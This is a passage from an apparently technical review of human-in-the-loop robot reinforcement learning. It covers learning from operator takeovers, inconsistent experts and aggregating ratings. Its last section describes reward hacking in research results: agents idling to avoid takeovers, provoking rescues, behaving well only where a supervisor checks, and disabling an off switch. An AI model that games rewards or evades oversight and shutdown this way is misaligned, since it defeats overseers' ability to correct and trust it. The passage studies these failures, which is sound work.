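HIL-SERL had the same 20 demonstrations but had to learn the whole task, so much of Res-HIL's lead on the cable tasks probably comes from its starting policy. The ablation on the easy peg task shows the effect of the penalties more clearly. Without them, learning was much slower and the operator had to keep stepping in throughout training. Removing the part that imitates the operator's corrections did far more damage, leaving success at 20 percent. The ablation did not test penalizing only the last step, so the benefit of spreading the penalty over three steps is unknown.

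### Finding the faulty stretch

PACT, the method of Liu and colleagues, searches the recording of the attempt for the mistake. Before training, it fits a progress model to 20 human demonstrations. The model compares the current camera images and robot position with those at the start and predicts how much of the task is complete, from 0 to 1. To train this model, PACT labels the demonstrations as if they advanced at a constant rate, so step 3 of a ten-step insertion counts as 30 percent complete.

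After a successful attempt that included a takeover, PACT runs the model over the whole recording. A suspect stretch begins where predicted progress falls by more than 0.045 within four steps. It ends when progress starts rising again for three steps in a row, or at the takeover if that doesn't happen. PACT then lowers the critic's targets for the steps in this stretch:

y = r + γQ(s′, a′) − ω × D

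D = max(0, Q(takeover state, robot's action) − Q(takeover state, expert's action))

D measures how far the critic's estimates conflict with the expert's choice at the takeover. The weight ω rises from 0.05 at the start of the stretch to 1 at the end, because Liu and colleagues consider the later steps more clearly linked to the takeover.

Suppose the model marks steps 4 to 6 of the plug example and the critic rates the robot's action at the takeover 1 point above the expert's. The targets for steps 4, 5 and 6 then fall by 0.05, 0.22 and 1. Bootstrapping also carries the reductions at steps 5 and 6 back to the mistake at step 4, so its value would fall by 0.05 + 0.9 × 0.22 + 0.81 × 1 = 1.06 in total, from 5.31 to 4.25.

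Liu and colleagues compared PACT with HIL-SERL on five tasks with a real robot arm. They also checked whether the critics overestimated the value of the suspect stretches by subtracting the actual discounted return from each critic's estimate.

| Task | Success, HIL-SERL | Success, PACT | Value error, HIL-SERL | Value error, PACT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pressing a toaster handle | 85% | 95% | +0.029 | −0.042 |
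| Inserting a block | 73% | 90% | +0.114 | −0.061 |
| Picking up a toy banana | 67% | 95% | +0.019 | −0.107 |
| Moving an aubergine to a plate | 55% | 70% | +0.054 | −0.146 |
| Moving a part between pegs | 10% | 62.5% | +0.060 | −0.152 |

PACT also reduced the average training time from 81 to 63 minutes and the share of steps under human control from 47 to 32 percent. Some of the improvement comes from a separate loss that moves the policy towards the expert's action and away from the robot's. On the block task, success after 30 minutes was 90 percent with both this loss and the correction to the critic, 80 percent without the loss, and 60 percent without the correction. The correction to the critic therefore mattered more, at least on that task.

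The value errors are harder to interpret. HIL-SERL overestimated the value of the suspect stretches on every task, as the plug example would suggest. PACT underestimated it on every task, and its error was larger than HIL-SERL's on four of the five. However, the return used for comparison includes the success that the expert rescued, so it is too high a standard for a robot acting alone, and a lower estimate may be more accurate. The check confirms that PACT removes the overestimate but can't show whether it removes too much.

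PACT can also stop correcting too early. Once the critic rates the expert's action above the robot's, D is 0 and the targets return to normal, although the reward for success still propagates back to the mistake. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that D gives the direction of the correction but not exactly how large it should be at each step.

### When progress is not steady

The progress model often appears to mark real problems. In the stretches it marked, the arm's direction differed from the nearest demonstration by an average of 64 to 83 degrees, depending on the task, compared with 39 to 55 degrees elsewhere. But the model was trained on the same demonstrations, so we would expect it to mark movements unlike them.

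Liu and colleagues mention that its assumption of steady progress fails on tasks that require backing up or repeating a movement. When a robot correctly pulls a jammed plug back to realign it, the images may look more like an earlier stage of the task, and the model could mark the retreat as a mistake. Conversely, pushing a misaligned plug towards the socket may look like progress until the plug jams.

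Stalls are also difficult, because PACT's rule requires a drop in progress and people often take over when progress has merely stopped. PACT's settings include a fallback window of five steps, presumably for takeovers without a detected drop. In the plug example, that window would cover steps 2 to 6, which include the mistake but also two good steps.

Zhu and colleagues avoid assuming steady progress by having the expert rate how late they took over, on a scale from 1 to 4. The expert does this after a takeover or once all the data are collected. A 1 means the car had made a minor mistake, a 2 means it would soon have crashed or had made another serious mistake, a 3 means it needed immediate rescue, and a 4 means the rescue came too late. Rating the delay is easier for people than naming the exact step at which things went wrong.

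Their method, LfDI (Learning from Delayed Intervention), uses the ratings to compare stretches of driving. If the expert was at least as tolerant during a stretch that led to a takeover as during one that didn't, the stretch that led to the takeover must contain more error. A network assigns a cost to every step and learns from these comparisons by applying the Bradley-Terry formula to the total cost of each stretch. Nobody labels individual steps. If drifting sideways is common before takeovers and rare elsewhere, the network can fit the comparisons by giving drifting a high cost, while the costs of harmless steps that occur in both kinds of stretch cancel out.

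On the motorway, cars trained with LfDI failed in 34 percent of tests, or 50 percent without extra recordings of unsupervised driving. The failure rate was 58 percent when rough ratings replaced the experts' own answers, so the quality of the answers mattered. Cars trained with the comparisons as their only source of costs failed in 99 percent of tests. Zhu and colleagues created LfDI's second source by adding random errors to the expert's actions and teaching the network to assign higher costs to larger errors.

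LfDI also needed a lot of supervision, with more than 2,200 takeovers on the motorway task. On a left turn across traffic, it needed about 1,000 takeovers and still failed 40 percent of the time, compared with 45 percent for HG-DAgger. The method also can't assign blame for a mistake that takes longer than its window to cause trouble.

### Stopping value at the takeover

Windows and penalties lower the value of a mistake but still allow the reward for a rescued success to reach it. *TORL-VLA* (2026) blocks that path with an additional critic, which it calls intervention-censored. The system works with short sequences of actions, but for single steps the critic's target would be

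y = r − c, for the robot's last step before a takeover

y = r + γQ(s′, a′), for other steps

where c is a fixed cost. With c = 1 and γ = 0.9, the robot's steps in the plug example get the same values as under RLIF, including −0.81 for the mistake. None of the 5.31 from the rescue reaches the mistake, and the system doesn't need to know where the mistake occurred.

The critic may wrongly treat a takeover as the end of the attempt. *The Geometry of Learning to Avoid Interventions* (2026) tested ending attempts at a takeover without penalizing the takeover itself. The agent learned to avoid takeovers above all else, and its success rate collapsed. The plug example shows why, since the robot loses 6.56 when everything after step 6 is ignored, far more than a typical takeover penalty. The paper therefore recommends keeping the value of the next state in the target, but this also gives the mistake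 credit for value that comes from a rescue.

*TORL-VLA* uses both kinds of critic. An ordinary critic still rewards success, including success after a takeover. The censored critic only discourages actions that it rates below those of the large pretrained model the policy is adjusting.

A real robot arm trained this way placed a coffee cup, closed a latch and moved an egg, succeeding in 89 of 90 trials across the three tasks. Without the censored critic, it succeeded in 81. The difference on each task was two or three trials out of 30, so chance may explain some of it. On the latch task, the arm also improved faster early in training with the censored critic.

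### A method that tolerates the leak

By contrast, Wang and Wang (2026), in *Max-Q Selective Imitation for Human-in-the-Loop Online Robot Learning*, train a critic without bootstrapping. It learns to predict the discounted return that followed each recorded action, including any success achieved by the expert. In the plug example, the mistake at step 4 would immediately get a target of 5.31, even if the robot could not yet recover by itself. Luo, Wang and colleagues criticise the method for this reason.

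It still learned quickly. A real robot arm picked up and inserted a USB plug with 99 percent success after 30 minutes, while HIL-SERL took about five hours to reach 100 percent. A simpler version that didn't plan several actions at once reached 96 percent in about an hour.

The way the policy uses the critic may explain this. For each recorded state, the method compares the critic's estimates for the recorded action and the one the current policy would choose, then trains the policy to imitate the action with the higher estimate. Once the policy has learned the right action at step 4 and the critic's estimate for it is about 7.29, the policy is no longer trained to imitate the mistake, whose estimate is 5.31. The policy also doesn't search all possible actions for the highest estimate, so it has fewer chances to exploit errors in the critic. But the mistake can still have the higher estimate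 if the policy proposes a good action and the critic's training data has no examples of that action succeeding.

Wang and Wang have not yet reported a test that changes only how the critic learns, so the recorded returns may not explain the speed. Their results suggest that a robot can learn a short insertion task despite the leak, since unaided successes soon become common. On longer tasks that the robot rarely completes alone, rescued attempts may be the only successes available, leaving the critic with nothing better to compare the mistake with.

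## Inconsistent and mistaken experts

The same expert may stop a robot early on one occasion and late on another, so a system cannot correct the timing by shifting every takeover back by the same number of steps. The expert may also steer the robot badly after taking over. The harm depends on whether these errors are random. If an expert is early as often as late, the average timing over many takeovers will still be roughly right. But if every expert objects to a fast movement that is actually harmless, more takeovers will only make the agent more certain that the movement is bad.

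A trainer whose standards rise as the agent improves may praise an action at first and criticise it later, so some feedback that seems inconsistent is not mistaken.

### How much takeover times vary

Zhang and colleagues measured how much operators vary in when they take over, using 100 videos of robots failing at 52 manipulation tasks. Two operators watched each video five times and marked when they would have taken over. The robot did the same thing each time, so all the variation came from the operators.

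More than half of the takeover times differed by over 10 frames, or a third of a second. The second operator was less consistent, with 39 percent of the times differing by 20 to 50 frames (0.7 to 1.7 seconds) and 13 percent by more than 100 frames (3.3 seconds). If a robot acts ten times a second, a difference of 3.3 seconds moves RLIF's penalty by 33 steps.

The operators had no real robot to protect, and after the first viewing they knew how each attempt would end. Live takeovers may therefore vary either more or less than these did.

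### How good the corrections were

The eight people in the study by Teegavarapu and colleagues all had experience controlling robots remotely, and they tended to step in when progress had stalled. They controlled the simulated robot for about 40,000 of the 200,000 steps recorded while it learned with HIL-SERL.

Teegavarapu and colleagues scored each action by how much it delayed the task:

score = steps to the goal after this action / steps to the goal after the best action

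Their critic can estimate these numbers because the only reward comes at the goal, so a state n steps away is worth about γⁿ. At γ = 0.99, a value of 0.90 means the goal is about 10 steps away, and 0.74 means about 30. If the best action in a state is worth 0.90, an action worth 0.74 scores about 30/10 = 3.

The trained policy scores 1 by definition, while human demonstrations averaged 1.91 and takeover actions 3.16. A threefold delay is surprisingly long because the score is calculated as if the trained policy continues after the one action. Close to the goal, though, a few lost steps can triple the time remaining, and the critic may undervalue actions that the trained policy rarely takes.

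Whole takeovers were often poor too. In 83 percent of them, the robot advanced more slowly than it would have under the trained policy, and this includes the 30 percent in which it ended up further from the goal.

Even so, the corrections were slightly better on balance than the actions they replaced. The person's action had a higher estimated value than the robot's in 52 to 70 percent of cases, depending on the participant. If the critic's estimates are right, a method that always ranks the expert's action above the robot's would get the order wrong in 30 to 48 percent of these corrections.

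### Why simulated experts can mislead

Training with people is slow, so researchers often develop their methods with simulated experts. Luo and colleagues tested RLIF with a simulated expert that judges single actions, so the penalty usually falls on a bad action. With people who react to stalled progress, the same penalty would often fall on an acceptable action. A method can therefore succeed in simulation because the simulated expert locates mistakes more precisely than people do.

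Teegavarapu and colleagues built a simulated expert that reacts to progress instead. Its probability of taking over is

α, if V(state now) − V(state k steps ago) < δ

β, otherwise

where V is the critic's estimate of a state's value. The settings that best matched the human data were k = 9 and δ = −0.158, so this expert reacts to a clear fall in value over nine steps. After taking over, it chooses actions with a partly trained policy that succeeds in about 50 to 70 percent of attempts.

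They compared it with two simulated experts, one that judges single actions and one that takes over at random, as often as people did. They tested on human data that they had not used to fit the settings.

| Simulated expert reacts to | Predicted takeovers that were correct | Human takeovers that it predicted |
|---|---|---|
| Recent progress | 17.5% | 60.6% |
| The value of a single action | 11.4% | 44.9% |
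| Nothing (random) | 8.4% | 8.4% |

The progress-based expert did best, but more than four in five of its predicted takeovers were wrong. It may still be good enough to choose between learning methods, which requires only that the better methods rank higher.

To test this, Teegavarapu and colleagues ranked six methods by their final success rate with four human supervisors and then with each simulated expert. They measured the agreement with Spearman's rank correlation, which for six methods is

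ρ = 1 − 6 × (sum of squared differences in rank) / 210

Identical rankings score 1, and swapping two neighbours lowers the score to 1 − 12/210 = 0.94. The progress-based expert scored 1.0, so it reproduced the human ranking exactly. The other two experts matched the human ranking less closely. HIL-SERL moved up under random takeovers and down under the single-action expert, which favoured HG-DAgger.

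A perfect score on six methods is not conclusive. HIL-SERL and RLIF both failed to learn with the human supervisors, so their relative order may be partly luck. The human ranking also comes from only two tasks, and a different set of methods could reveal differences between the simulated expert and real people.

When the simulated expert's actions came from a policy that always succeeded, most methods learned well and HG-DAgger was competitive. With weaker experts, the other methods fell further behind Q-OIL. Tests with a flawless expert can therefore hide a method's poor performance with ordinary human corrections.

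### Learning the spread of returns

Zhang and colleagues designed GAINS to learn from takeovers despite their irregular timing. Because operators are inconsistent, the same action in nearly the same state may lead to a takeover on one attempt and to success without one on the next. GAINS trains a critic to estimate the distribution of returns, whereas an ordinary critic learns only their average.

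Each of its two critics outputs 25 numbers for an action, which represent different levels of the return, from bad outcomes to good ones. Each number has a level τ between 0 and 1, and its training error has the weight

τ, if the estimate is too low

1 − τ, if the estimate is too high

At τ = 0.1, the loss penalizes overestimates nine times as heavily as underestimates of the same size, so this output settles near the bottom of the range, while at τ = 0.9 it settles near the top. GAINS also discards the highest estimates when calculating the critic's targets, because critics tend to overestimate.

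During training, the robot samples several possible actions from its policy, averages only the lower part of each action's predicted returns, and carries out the action with the highest average. This can favor a steady action that always returns 3 over a risky one that returns 9 or −1 with equal probability, even though the risky action's overall average is 4.

| Part of the returns that counts | Risky action | Steady action | Choice |
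|---|---|---|---|
| All | 4 | 3 | Risky |
| Lowest 90% | 3.44 | 3 | Risky |
| Lowest 70% | 1.86 | 3 | Steady |
| Lowest 50% | −1 | 3 | Steady |

Zhang and colleagues use the lowest 50 or 70 percent, depending on the task. Their rule is somewhat milder in practice than the table suggests, because GAINS squares errors up to a size of 10, which spreads the outputs for the risky action evenly between −1 and 9 instead of clustering them at the two ends. The lower half then averages 1.5, not −1, though the robot would still choose the steady action.

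The caution applies only to this choice among sampled actions. The policy itself learns to maximise the average, so GAINS makes the robot's experiments safer without making the policy avoid every risk.

#### Results and ablations

In simulation, human operators decided when to take over, but a trained policy chose the corrective actions. GAINS did best on the two harder tasks. At arranging boxes, it reached 94 percent success, beating RLIF by 44 percent, AWAC by 63 percent, HIL-SERL by 67 percent and Sirius by 75 percent. RLIF also received a success reward here. AWAC mainly copies recorded actions that its critic rates highly, and Sirius is an imitation method that gives more weight to corrections.

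On the two easier tasks, AWAC did about as well as GAINS. Zhang and colleagues attribute this to the simulated corrections being reliable enough to copy. When the researchers disturbed the robot on all four tasks, for instance by adding noise to its actions, GAINS recovered in 80 percent of trials, 43 percent more than HIL-SERL.

When human operators supplied the corrections, a real robot arm also learned to pick up a spoon and insert a USB plug. Its success rate passed 90 percent after 35 to 60 minutes, and it finished the tasks faster than the human demonstrations did.

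The ablations used the box task. When the robot no longer chose actions cautiously, success fell by 13 percent and the robot committed 28 more safety violations during training. Replacing the spread of returns with a single average also clearly reduced success.

The degree of caution mattered mainly at the extremes. Counting the lowest 90 percent of returns gave a final success rate below 80 percent on the box task. As in the example, so little caution lets a possible success outweigh the risk of a takeover. Counting only the lowest 10 percent slowed learning on an easier task, because the robot avoided actions that could have succeeded.

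These results support learning the spread of returns, but they don't show that inconsistent timing is why it helps. Returns also vary because the robot tries different actions later in an attempt, and discarding the highest estimates could help even with a perfectly consistent supervisor. For the two harder tasks, Zhang and colleagues used GAINS itself with a more detailed reward to train the policies that supplied the corrections. Every method received the same corrections, but corrections from another source might have suited the other methods better.

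### Copying experts only where they are consistent

GAINS deals with unreliable timing, but the replacement actions are unreliable too, and more so at some moments than others. Zhao, Jin and colleagues (2025), in *Real-world Reinforcement Learning from Suboptimal Interventions*, studied a robot that hangs a decorative knot on a hook. In 20 demonstrations, people picked up the knot in much the same way each time, but their movements varied widely as they guided it onto the hook.

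Their method, SiLRI, uses this variation to decide how closely the robot should follow the expert. One network learns the expert's average action in each state and its standard deviation σ. The policy should then satisfy

squared distance from the expert's average action ≤ 6σ + 0.1

If σ is 0.02, the limit is 0.22, and if σ is 0.1, it is 0.7. The robot therefore has more freedom where the expert is inconsistent. To enforce the limit, training reduces

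[−Q(s, a) + λ(s) × squared distance] / (1 + λ(s))

where Q is the critic's value for the policy's action. A separate network raises the weight λ(s) while the policy is outside the limit and lowers it towards 0 once the policy is inside. At λ = 3, imitation gets 75 percent of the weight and the critic 25 percent. At λ = 0.3, imitation gets only 23 percent. On a cabinet-opening task, the average λ quickly rose above 1 and later settled around 0.3, so the robot mostly copied the expert at first and then relied more on its critic.

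#### How SiLRI performed

The benefit was largest for hanging the knot. SiLRI reached a stable 100 percent success rate after 60 minutes, while HG-DAgger fell to 40 percent as operators added more poor corrections. HIL-SERL never completed the task by itself in the final tests.

An ablation on closing a bin tested whether varying λ helped. With λ fixed at 0.5, the robot learned just as quickly at first, but its performance declined as the expert made more poor corrections. Without imitation, it reached a similar success rate about 13 minutes later. The expert's actions thus mainly saved time, and varying λ kept them from lowering performance later.

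Zhao, Jin and colleagues also compared a skilled operator, who needed 99 steps on average to push a T-shaped block into place, with an unskilled one who needed 125. SiLRI averaged about 74 percent success late in training, while HG-DAgger averaged 63 percent after an hour, with a wider gap between the operators. But each method had only one training run per operator, so ordinary variation between runs could explain much of the difference.

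The operators used written rules to make the timing of their interventions more consistent. They controlled the first three to five attempts completely. After that, they let the robot continue even after a serious deviation, and stepped in earlier only if it made the same deviation twice. After five failures in a row, they demonstrated the whole task again. Zhao, Jin and colleagues found such rules useful for every reinforcement learning method they tested, although people could not follow them strictly.

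#### When consistency is a poor guide

Consistent corrections can still be wrong. An operator who always approaches the socket at the wrong angle has a small σ, so SiLRI would keep the robot close to the mistake. Expert actions may also vary because there are several good solutions. If one operator grasps a block from the left and another from the right, their average action leads straight at the block. The large σ lets the robot deviate from that average, but the system learns little from two good corrections.

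A critic can reveal a consistent mistake by rating the expert's action below the robot's, but only once its estimates are accurate enough.

### Different trust for different joints

An operator may also be precise in one part of a correction and careless in another, such as by raising the robot's arm by the right amount each time while turning its wrist at random. SiLRI has only one σ per state, so it applies the same level of trust to the whole action. *BEE* (Zhao, Yan and colleagues, 2026) sets a separate level of trust for each dimension of the action, such as the angle of one joint.

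BEE starts with a pretrained vision-language-action model that proposes movements. A second network learns how a person would change each proposal and how much such changes vary. A third network adjusts the proposals to maximise the critic's value, subject to

average over all dimensions of (robot's action − expected corrected action)² / σ² ≤ 0.3

Suppose a robot has two joints, with σ = 0.1 for the first and 0.3 for the second. If the robot deviates by 0.1 on only the first joint, the average is 0.5, which exceeds the limit. The same deviation on only the second joint gives 0.06, which is allowed. As in SiLRI, a learned weight for each state determines how strongly training enforces the limit.

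When humans corrected the robot as it plugged in a phone charger, their corrections varied about three times as much on the least consistent joint as on the most consistent one. Because the formula squares σ, this threefold difference in spread becomes a ninefold difference in weight.

The table compares success rates with those of RLT, which also starts from the pretrained model but replaces the model's proposals with human corrections when training the policy.

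| Task | Pretrained model | RLT | BEE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plugging in a phone charger | 90% | 58% | 100% |
| Hanging up a snack packet | 0% | 22% | 85% |
| Aligning a cloth | 37% | 73% | 90% |
| Placing a bowl (simulation) | 28% | 77% | 90% |

All methods had the same number of robot attempts. RLT eventually reached 97 percent success on the charger task, but needed about three times as much data. The success rates on the charger and cloth tasks cover only the final, most precise phase.

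Zhao, Yan and colleagues also report that SiLRI never succeeded at hanging the snack packet or placing the bowl. That comparison is weak evidence about separate trust for each dimension, because SiLRI had to learn these long tasks without the pretrained model. A fairer test replaced BEE's separate limits with a single one per state and kept everything else the same. This version matched BEE on the charger task but did far worse at hanging the snack packet. Copying the raw corrections also did badly on the snack packet task.

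BEE's estimates of σ are less reliable where it has few corrections, and it has not been tried with several operators. If two people correct the same joint in different but individually consistent ways, BEE would treat their disagreement as noise.

### When several experts disagree

Ratings and comparisons often come from several people, and even qualified experts may judge the same behaviour differently. Recent figures from psychiatry show how much the agreement depends on the case. In *Ask Before You Diagnose* (2026), two psychiatrists labelled clinical notes for a test of language models. Among cases to which at least one of them gave a particular diagnosis, both gave it in

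- 92.4 percent for moderate recurrent depression
- 69.3 percent for paranoid schizophrenia
- 62.8 percent for unspecified dementia.

This measure is strict because it leaves out cases in which neither psychiatrist gave the diagnosis. If each psychiatrist diagnosed dementia in 100 patients, 62.8 percent would mean that both diagnosed it in about 77 patients. Most of their disagreements were about whether a note contained enough information for a diagnosis.

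In *MiraMind* (2025), two psychiatrists checked each other's ratings of AI-written research summaries. They disagreed on 16 of 120, or 13 percent, mainly borderline cases. They might have disagreed more often if they had rated the summaries separately, because people are probably more likely to accept a judgement they can see than to reach the same one independently.

#### What a split vote means

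Suppose 70 percent of expert judgements favour answer A over answer B. This could happen because every expert prefers A but chooses wrongly 30 percent of the time, or because nobody makes mistakes and 30 percent of the experts prefer B. In both cases, two randomly chosen experts agree 58 percent of the time (0.7² + 0.3²), so we can't tell from the agreement rate which explanation is right.

A reward model trained on the pooled choices can't distinguish mistakes from real differences in preference. If 70 percent of the experts choose answer A and 30 percent choose B, the model learns a score difference of log(0.7/0.3) = 0.85 in favour of A under the Bradley-Terry formula, and an agent that maximises the score will always produce A. This is right if the 30 percent made mistakes, but if they really preferred B, the agent ignores almost a third of the experts. With an even split, the model learns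 that the two answers are equally good, even though there may be no expert who thinks so.

Asking the same people again, as Zhang and colleagues did with their videos, would distinguish experts who make random mistakes from those with firm preferences. The first group would repeat their own choices only 58 percent of the time, while the second would always repeat them.

*Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback* (2026) combines ratings by certified experts with an analysis of their reasoning. It argues that real differences between experts are common enough to matter in mental health. It also argues that better instructions or training might reduce measurement errors, but that averaging ratings cannot resolve a disagreement between experts who follow different, coherent clinical philosophies.

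Disagreement between experts also limits how accurate a reward model can appear. In the example, even a perfect model would match only 70 percent of individual judgements. Some mismatches between Chakrabarty and colleagues' reward model and individual writers may likewise occur because the writers disagree with each other.

#### Averaging

The simplest way to combine ratings is to average them. If each rating consists of the true quality, a bias that all raters share and an independent individual error, the expected squared error of the average of n ratings is

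bias² + σ²/n

where σ is the standard deviation of the individual errors. With a shared bias of 1 point and σ = 2, the error is 5 for one rater, 1.4 for ten and 1.04 for a hundred. More raters can never bring it below 1.

Asking ten raters once each is more useful than asking one rater ten times. Averaging one rater's repeated answers evens out momentary slips, but not that rater's strictness. Averaging across ten raters also evens out differences in strictness, unless they all lean the same way. For example, Knox and Stone found that nearly all their trainers tended to praise more than criticise, and averaging would not remove that bias.

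#### Weighting by reliability

If some experts are better than others, their judgements can count for more. The formula that Griffith and colleagues use for a single trainer extends to several, provided that their errors are independent. Suppose that an expert who is right 90 percent of the time calls an action good, while two who are right 60 percent of the time call it bad. A majority vote says "bad". The odds that the action is good are

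(0.9/0.1) × (0.4/0.6) × (0.4/0.6) = 4

so the probability is 80 percent. Singh and colleagues' proposed factor for doctors' skill brings the same idea into a reward model.

Engineers rarely know how reliable each expert is. They can estimate it by starting with the majority's answers, weighting each expert by how often they agree with those answers, recalculating the answers with these weights, and repeating until the results stop changing. This works well when experts make independent mistakes. When most of them share a mistake, the procedure treats it as the correct answer and reduces the weight of the experts who were right. It would also reduce the weight of experts who consistently hold a minority view, even if they never make errors.

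#### Keeping the disagreement

A system can instead store every judgement with the rater's identity and train a model to predict the whole range of opinions. Suppose five experts score one answer 9, 9, 9, 2 and 1, and all give another answer 5. The first answer has the higher average, 6 against 5, but the second is the better choice if the two low scores come from experts who noticed a danger that the others missed. The cautious rule from GAINS would favour the second answer because it compares the averages of the lowest 40 percent of scores, which are 1.5 for the first answer and 5 for the second.

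Such a rule, however, gives a small group something close to a veto when it is applied to opinions. Two experts who dislike an unfamiliar but effective treatment could block it as easily as two who have recognised a real risk. The range of scores shows that the experts disagree but not who is right, so the system may have to ask for their reasons or refer the case to someone else. In *Ask Before You Diagnose*, a third psychiatrist settled disputes about whether a note was sufficient. This produces a single label for training, but if the dispute comes from different clinical philosophies, the label depends on the third psychiatrist's own.

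A bias that all experts share produces no disagreement, so none of these methods can detect it. Detecting it requires evidence other than the ratings. A robot, for example, can test whether the plug went in. If supervisors sometimes let the robot finish a movement that they all tend to interrupt, training a critic on the test results may show that the movement is harmless. There may be no comparable test for the tone of a reply to a distressed patient, or the result may come months later.

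## How agents exploit the correction signal

An agent trained on corrections learns whatever behaviour earns the most reward, which may differ from what the expert wants. It can avoid takeovers by doing nothing, get into trouble so that the expert finishes the task, or produce a result that only looks right. Researchers call this reward gaming or reward hacking. Training strengthens any behaviour that scores well, so reward hacking doesn't require an intention to deceive.

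### Doing nothing

In RLIF, the method of Luo and colleagues, only takeovers affect the reward. A robot that never moves therefore earns the maximum of 0 as long as nobody interrupts it, which is as much as a robot can earn by inserting the plug perfectly.

The penalty favours a working robot only if the supervisor also takes over from an idle one. Suppose an inexperienced robot's attempts lead to a takeover 80 percent of the time, for an average return of −0.8 without discounting. If the supervisor always takes over from an idle robot, idling earns −1 and trying is better. If the supervisor does so only half the time, idling earns −0.5 and is better than trying. Discounting also favours waiting, since a robot that can't avoid a takeover still gains by delaying it.

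In the study by Teegavarapu and colleagues, people tended to take over when progress stalled, which would close much of this loophole. RLIF's simulated expert might not close it, because it usually tolerates any action worth more than about 97 percent of its own. In a task with a single reward at the end, pausing for one step delays the reward by only one step, so at γ = 0.99 the pause is still worth 99 percent of the best action. The expert judges each step separately, so it would accept any number of these pauses in a row.

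A completely idle robot is so far only a prediction from RLIF's rewards, and RLIF's real robot arm learned both of its tasks. But experiments have produced milder versions of this behavior. Zhang and colleagues attributed RLIF's collapse in performance on a cabinet-opening task to takeover avoidance. Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017), in *Deep reinforcement learning from human preferences*, trained a Pong agent on a reward model that had received all its labels at the start of training. The agent sometimes learned to avoid losing points but not to score them, which led to rallies that repeated the same sequence endlessly. Orseau and Armstrong (2016), in *Safely Interruptible Agents*, cite a program that learned to pause Tetris forever to avoid losing.

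Adding a success reward and a small penalty per step makes idling less attractive. Supervisors can agree to take over from any robot that stays idle for more than a few seconds, but this would also penalise useful waiting, such as letting a swinging cable settle.

### When a learner ignores interruptions

Orseau and Armstrong wanted to let people interrupt an agent without changing what it learns. In their example, a robot earns 0.6 for sorting boxes inside a warehouse and 1 for carrying in a box from outside. It rains half the time, and if the robot is outside, a person has to shut it down and bring it in, so it earns nothing. If the robot treats these shutdowns as part of the task, a trip outside is worth only 0.5 on average, so it learns to stay inside, although its designers consider the outdoor work more important.

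They propose treating an interruption as a temporary change to the agent's policy instead. An agent is safely interruptible if it eventually learns the policy that would be best if nobody ever interrupted it again. Q-learning, a standard off-policy algorithm, has this property because its training target is

r + γ max Q(s′, a′)

The Q-learning target uses the value of the best action in the next state, even if the operator forced the agent to take a different one. Sarsa, another standard algorithm, uses the value of the action the agent actually took, so interruptions affect what it learns.

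The proof uses two states and γ = 0.5. One policy earns 1 per step but passes through a state in which the operator may force a worthless action. Another earns 0.9 per step and stays in the state where the operator never interrupts. Without interruptions, the policies are worth 2 and 1.8. If the operator interrupts at least half the time, the first is worth at most 1.75, so Sarsa learns to avoid the state where it can be interrupted. Q-learning still values the first policy at 2 and chooses it.

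Sarsa becomes safely interruptible if its target uses an action drawn from the agent's own policy instead of the forced one. The usual critic target already uses the action the policy would choose next.

A takeover penalty removes the indifference because it is part of the reward r, which every target includes. If each shutdown costs the warehouse robot c, the Q-value of a trip outside is 1 − 0.5c, ignoring discounting. With c = 1, the value is 0.5 and the robot stays inside again. RLIF deliberately makes the agent sensitive to takeovers so that it learns from them. But the robot gets the same penalty whether its own mistake or rain caused the takeover.

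The guarantee for Q-learning holds only with a correct task reward, a finite number of states and an agent that keeps trying every action in every state. Interruptions must also leave the agent some chance to explore, so the probability that they take effect may approach 1 only gradually. A neural network trained for an hour on a real robot meets none of the conditions on exploration. Orseau and Armstrong leave open whether algorithms that search directly for a high-scoring policy can be made safe as easily.

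Langlois and Everitt (2021), in *How RL Agents Behave When Their Actions Are Modified*, tested one such algorithm, evolution strategies. It tries variations of a policy and keeps the changes that raise the total score. The agent chooses between doing a task in simulation and doing it in reality. Doing the task as intended earns 0 in simulation and 2 in reality, and exploiting a flaw in the reward earns 1 more in either place. When the agent chooses reality, a supervisor first runs its policy in simulation. If the policy exploits the flaw there, the supervisor stops the real attempt and the agent loses 3.

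| Algorithm | Place chosen | Behaviour in simulation | Behaviour in reality | Reward for this choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Q-learning and the modified Sarsa | Reality | Cheats | Tries to cheat | −3 |
| Ordinary Sarsa | Simulation | Cheats | Tries to cheat | 1 |
| Evolution strategies | Reality | Works honestly | Cheats | 3 |

Each algorithm reached the same result in all 100 training runs. Evolution strategies earned the most reward by behaving well only where the supervisor was checking. Langlois and Everitt argue that Q-learning and the modified Sarsa may be preferable despite their low reward, because their failed attempts to cheat show the supervisor that the reward has a flaw.

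In a second test, ordinary Sarsa and evolution strategies learned to disable an off switch, while Q-learning and the modified Sarsa left it alone. Their indifference to interference with their actions was a disadvantage in a third test, where a bottle of whisky gave a small reward but made the agent's later actions partly random. Both drank it because they ignored the randomness, even though they had caused it by drinking.

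### Getting into trouble to be rescued

An agent may learn to provoke help if the help is valuable and carries no penalty. *Efficient Learning of Safe Driving Policy via Human-AI Copilot Optimization* (Li, Peng and Zhou, 2022) explains how this could happen when a human and an agent share control of a car. The critic learns the value of their combined driving, so it can give a high value to actions that work only because the human steps in. The agent might then steer off the road whenever it is near the edge, which forces the human to take over and demonstrate good driving.

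*HAIM-DRL* (2024) found that the car tended to drive straight towards the road boundary when the part of the system that discourages takeovers was removed. The paper concluded that the agent had learned to exploit the human's readiness to step in, but a car that had failed to learn to steer might do the same. Comparing the car's driving with and without a supervisor in the same places would help to separate the two explanations.

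A bonus for expert-controlled steps creates this incentive directly, which is why Peng and colleagues rejected one. The success reward can also create it if the expert is faster than the robot. Suppose that success earns 10 and γ = 0.97, as in *Res-HIL* and Zhang and colleagues' system. The robot would need 20 more steps to finish alone, while an expert who took over now would finish in 8. If the critic counts the expert's success as the robot's own, the two choices are worth

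continuing alone: 10 × 0.97²⁰ = 5.44

provoking a takeover: 10 × 0.97⁸ = 7.84

Continuing would be better only if the takeover penalty were above 2.40. The largest penalty for a single step is 0.05 in *Res-HIL* and 1 in Zhang and colleagues' system.

Orseau and Armstrong's argument implies that a critic that bootstraps from its own policy's next action should eventually stop attributing the expert's skill to the robot. Early in training, however, most of the recorded actions after a takeover are the expert's, so the critic has little data on how the robot would perform in those situations.

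#### Charging for the takeover

Li and colleagues counter the incentive with a mild penalty for actions that trigger a takeover. The penalty depends on the cosine similarity between the agent's action and the human's, which measures how closely the two actions point in the same direction. A second critic learns to predict the total penalty from future takeovers, and the policy trains on both critics. The penalty applies only at the first step of a takeover, because the agent may later propose an action that differs from the human's but would also have rescued the car.

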